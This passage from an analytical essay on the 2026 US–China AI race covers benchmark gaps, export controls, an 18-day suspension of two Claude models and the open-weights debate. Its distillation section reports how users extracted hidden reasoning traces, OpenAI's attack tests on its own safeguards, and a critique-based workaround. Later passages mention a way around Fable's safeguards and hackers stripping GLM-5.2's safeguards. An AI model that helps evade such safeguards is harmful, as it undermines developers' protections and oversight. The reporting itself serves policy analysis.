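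Benchmark scores also seem to show the gap widening, but the way they are measured changed. Tom's Hardware cites late-November results on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. LeMagIT's *GLM 5.2* gives June scores on the same index.

| | June 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American model | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
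| Leading Chinese model | GLM-5.2: 51 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 |
| Gap | 9 points | 18 points |

The gap doubled, and the leading Chinese score fell even though newer Chinese models had come out. That was probably because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before the later scores, not because Chinese models got worse. Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. American models had also improved, so some of the widening may be real, but these scores can't show how much.

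### Making distillation harder

Distillers especially want a model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working through a problem, before answering. A trace contains the intermediate steps, including corrected mistakes, so a student model learns more from it than from the answer alone. American companies usually hide these traces, but users have found ways to extract them.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut distillers' data collection by about 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how they work. Older Claude models with weaker protection can no longer read the traces of newer ones. Two filters look for requests meant to draw out hidden reasoning. Anthropic also links suspicious accounts by their wording, timing and payment details, and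 sometimes bans a network within two hours. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

OpenAI tested its protection by attacking it. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026) gives the results for GPT-6 Astra with its earlier safeguards and for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average number of attempts needed for one success is 1 divided by that chance.

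| Target of the attack | Success before | Success after | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54% | 0.2% | From about 2 to 500 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | From about 4 to 111 |

A Chinese researcher quoted by unwire.hk gives a milder figure, saying that it may now take ten attempts to get useful training data that once took one. The researcher may have been counting any usable answer, while OpenAI measured the extraction of hidden reasoning. Developers also have to spend more time sorting and cleaning what they get.

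These figures cover individual companies' services, and distillers can switch to others. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were relying on GPT-6 Astra. In December, its *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese companies had turned to Google. Reuters' sources say Moonshot is also distilling Meta's models. A developer that took equal amounts of data from three companies would lose 63 per cent of it if two of them cut its supply by 95 per cent, but it could recover much of the loss by querying the third company's model more.

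Chinese developers have also changed their methods. In one method SBS describes, an American model and the developer's own model answer the same question. The American model then reviews the other model's answer and suggests corrections. This gives the developer useful feedback without exposing the hidden reasoning.

The safeguards seem to have slowed some companies. Besides the delay to GLM-5.5, there is a claim from one of Reuters' sources that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot. That claim is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's statement in July that Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, not because of distillation. The sources are also anonymous, and a company with a late model has a reason to blame someone else. A model as large as GLM-5.5 would be difficult to finish on time even without the safeguards.

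Zhipu kept making progress. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation mostly affect intermediate releases like this one, because they depend on post-training. He said that losing computing power does more harm to the large initial training run for a flagship model.

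Even with those doubts, this is the strongest recent evidence that followers benefit from access to a leader's models. Chinese developers also wanted the newest models in particular, and answers from older models were evidently not a full substitute. When Anthropic released a new Claude during MiniMax's campaign early this year, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

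### Eighteen days without two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to turn both models off for every customer to comply. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

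The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them. Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

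Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) repeats critics' argument that the shutdown gave Chinese open developers valuable time. But the shutdown cannot have produced GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes much longer than a day. 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), published on 14 June, mentions that some subscribers had already been testing it for a couple of days. At most, the order affected when Zhipu released the model and how much attention it got. Lambert thinks Zhipu chose the unusual Saturday release to take advantage of the mood.

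Chinese developers probably also gained little time. The order did not stop all of Anthropic's research, and even if it had, 18 days would be a small part of a lag of several months. The order could still hurt the leader in other ways, because Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to its best models and customers learned that Washington could take a model away without warning.

The cut-off was too short and too narrow to test whether access helps followers. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and the campaign it attributes to Alibaba ran from May to July. The White House says Moonshot distilled a Claude Fable model to build Kimi K3, which came out in July. Fable 5 had been public for about three days before the order and returned on 1 July, so Moonshot would have had less than four weeks with it. If the accusation is correct, a few weeks of access is enough to learn something useful,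 and an 18-day interruption does little to prevent it.

### Results that laboratories kept to themselves

Laboratories have also restricted what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, that delay could remove much of a paper's value to them, because they will often have matched the capability, or nearly done so, by the time the paper comes out.

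Epoch AI's measurements show no clear effect from the restrictions. Open models lagged only slightly further behind in early 2026 than before. But developers were distilling closed models throughout, and Chinese laboratories could still read each other's papers. For example, GLM-5.2 handles long texts with a method that builds on a technique from DeepSeek and, according to LeMagIT, cuts part of the computation by 75 per cent.

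Anthropic's secrecy now extends to how it does research. In November the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The company is in a good position to judge that, but it has commercial reasons to keep secrets, and its belief is not a measurement of what rivals would gain.

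The redactions also kept foreign governments from seeing evidence that METR saw, which makes it harder for them to tell whether a leading developer is racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that uncertainty undermines restraint.

### Restrictions from Beijing

China has also restricted access to American chips. In August 2025 Beijing warned companies against buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) says officials cited security and quality. Part of China's chip shortage therefore comes from its own policy rather than from American export controls.

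Beijing may also stop foreigners from using its best models. According to reports from July, officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models (Jamison, 2026, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*). President Xi Jinping publicly called for openness in AI the same month. Chinese companies still led in open weights in late November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Alibaba kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 private and offered only paid access.

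An export ban on Chinese models would probably do little to slow China, because its companies could still share work at home. It would affect states far behind the leaders much more, because they mostly download Chinese models. They could keep the models they already had, but would get better ones only if another country released them.

### The dispute over American open models

In 2026 American politicians, companies and researchers argued over whether to restrict open models, often conflating proposals that would have different effects. Rostoum describes a White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models in order to protect American companies from competition. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* is about a proposal to stop American developers from releasing the weights of their most advanced models. Only the second proposal bears directly on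 whether openness helps followers, because a ban on using Chinese models in the United States would not take any knowledge away from Chinese researchers.

More than 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter against banning open weights, and OpenAI joined them days later. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that distillation is a normal technique that the law should restrict only when it amounts to misappropriation. Many signatories profit when open models spread. Anthropic, which sells closed models, also opposed the White House ban but wanted limits on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model.

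Supporters of restriction argue that followers depend on the leader's work, and they have good evidence for this on distillation. Besides the apparent slowdown this autumn, The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents. The review found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, often to train smaller and cheaper models, and that Beijing encourages it.

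But all of this evidence concerns paid access to closed models, which restricting American open weights would not prevent. Chinese developers also have less to learn from American open models now that their own are better. There is even less evidence about papers. DeepSeek's use of PPO shows that American papers helped in the past, but nobody has tested what would happen if new ones stopped appearing.

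Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards. This is a stronger argument for keeping weights closed than the risk of China catching up. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions, mentions that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards this way within weeks of its release.

Opponents of restrictions argue that if weights were restricted, Chinese models would fill the gap. This is their best argument about weights, because Chinese models have already filled much of that gap. Just Security reports that they accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, but a state that wants a capable model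 needs only one copy.

The argument is weaker for the most advanced closed models. R Street says GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models. One test reported by Inc. Russia found a gap of that size, with GLM-5.2 solving 66 per cent of a set of data tasks in three attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 solving 67 per cent. But on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26. Analysts at the bank Jefferies doubted that Zhipu had enough computing power to serve large customers. A user who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to GLM-5.2, but would have to accept a worse model for difficult work.

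R Street's best example of a failed restriction is Anthropic's decision in April to give only a few organisations access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws. Within weeks, two security companies got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together. They already knew there were flaws to find, which makes searching easier. Even so, the example suggests that limiting access to one model may do little to contain a skill that weaker models partly share.

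The effect of an American ban on open weights depends largely on whether Beijing lets Chinese companies keep releasing strong models. While they do, a ban would give up American influence and deny very little to anyone. If China also stopped releasing its best models, American restrictions would matter a great deal to states far behind, which might have nowhere else to get a frontier-level model.

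**The leader would lose outside contributions.** Opponents point out that American technology was built on shared software, and R Street gives the example of Linux, the operating system that runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Programmers can read and correct Linux's code, but they can't read a model's weights in the same way, so the comparison fits papers and training code better than weights. GRPO and Muon are closer examples, because Chinese laboratories published improvements that American developers adopted or could adopt. None of these examples shows how much a leading company would lose by publishing nothing itself, because it could still read what others published. It would lose more if others stopped publishing in response.

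**Restricted states would become self-sufficient.** The November rule has changed what Chinese companies say they will do. On the day it took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Chinese chips would support all the company's training. A day later, MiniMax's chief executive told staff that the company would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster. Some people in China make a similar argument about restrictions on distillation. One commentator quoted by unwire.hk thinks companies spent so much on copying that they neglected their own research, and noticed only when copying became harder.

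It is unclear whether Chinese developers can manage without American chips. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the best manufacturing equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, an Nvidia Rubin chip can do roughly 17 to 25 times as much low-precision computation as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Jamison sees a Chinese model released in June, reportedly trained on Chinese chips, as a sign that export controls can't solve the problem. But one model doesn't show that Chinese factories could supply enough chips for the whole industry.

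Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The United States would then lose the ability to threaten to withhold chips if China broke an agreement. Triolo thinks 2027 will show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs nearly as well as Western ones.
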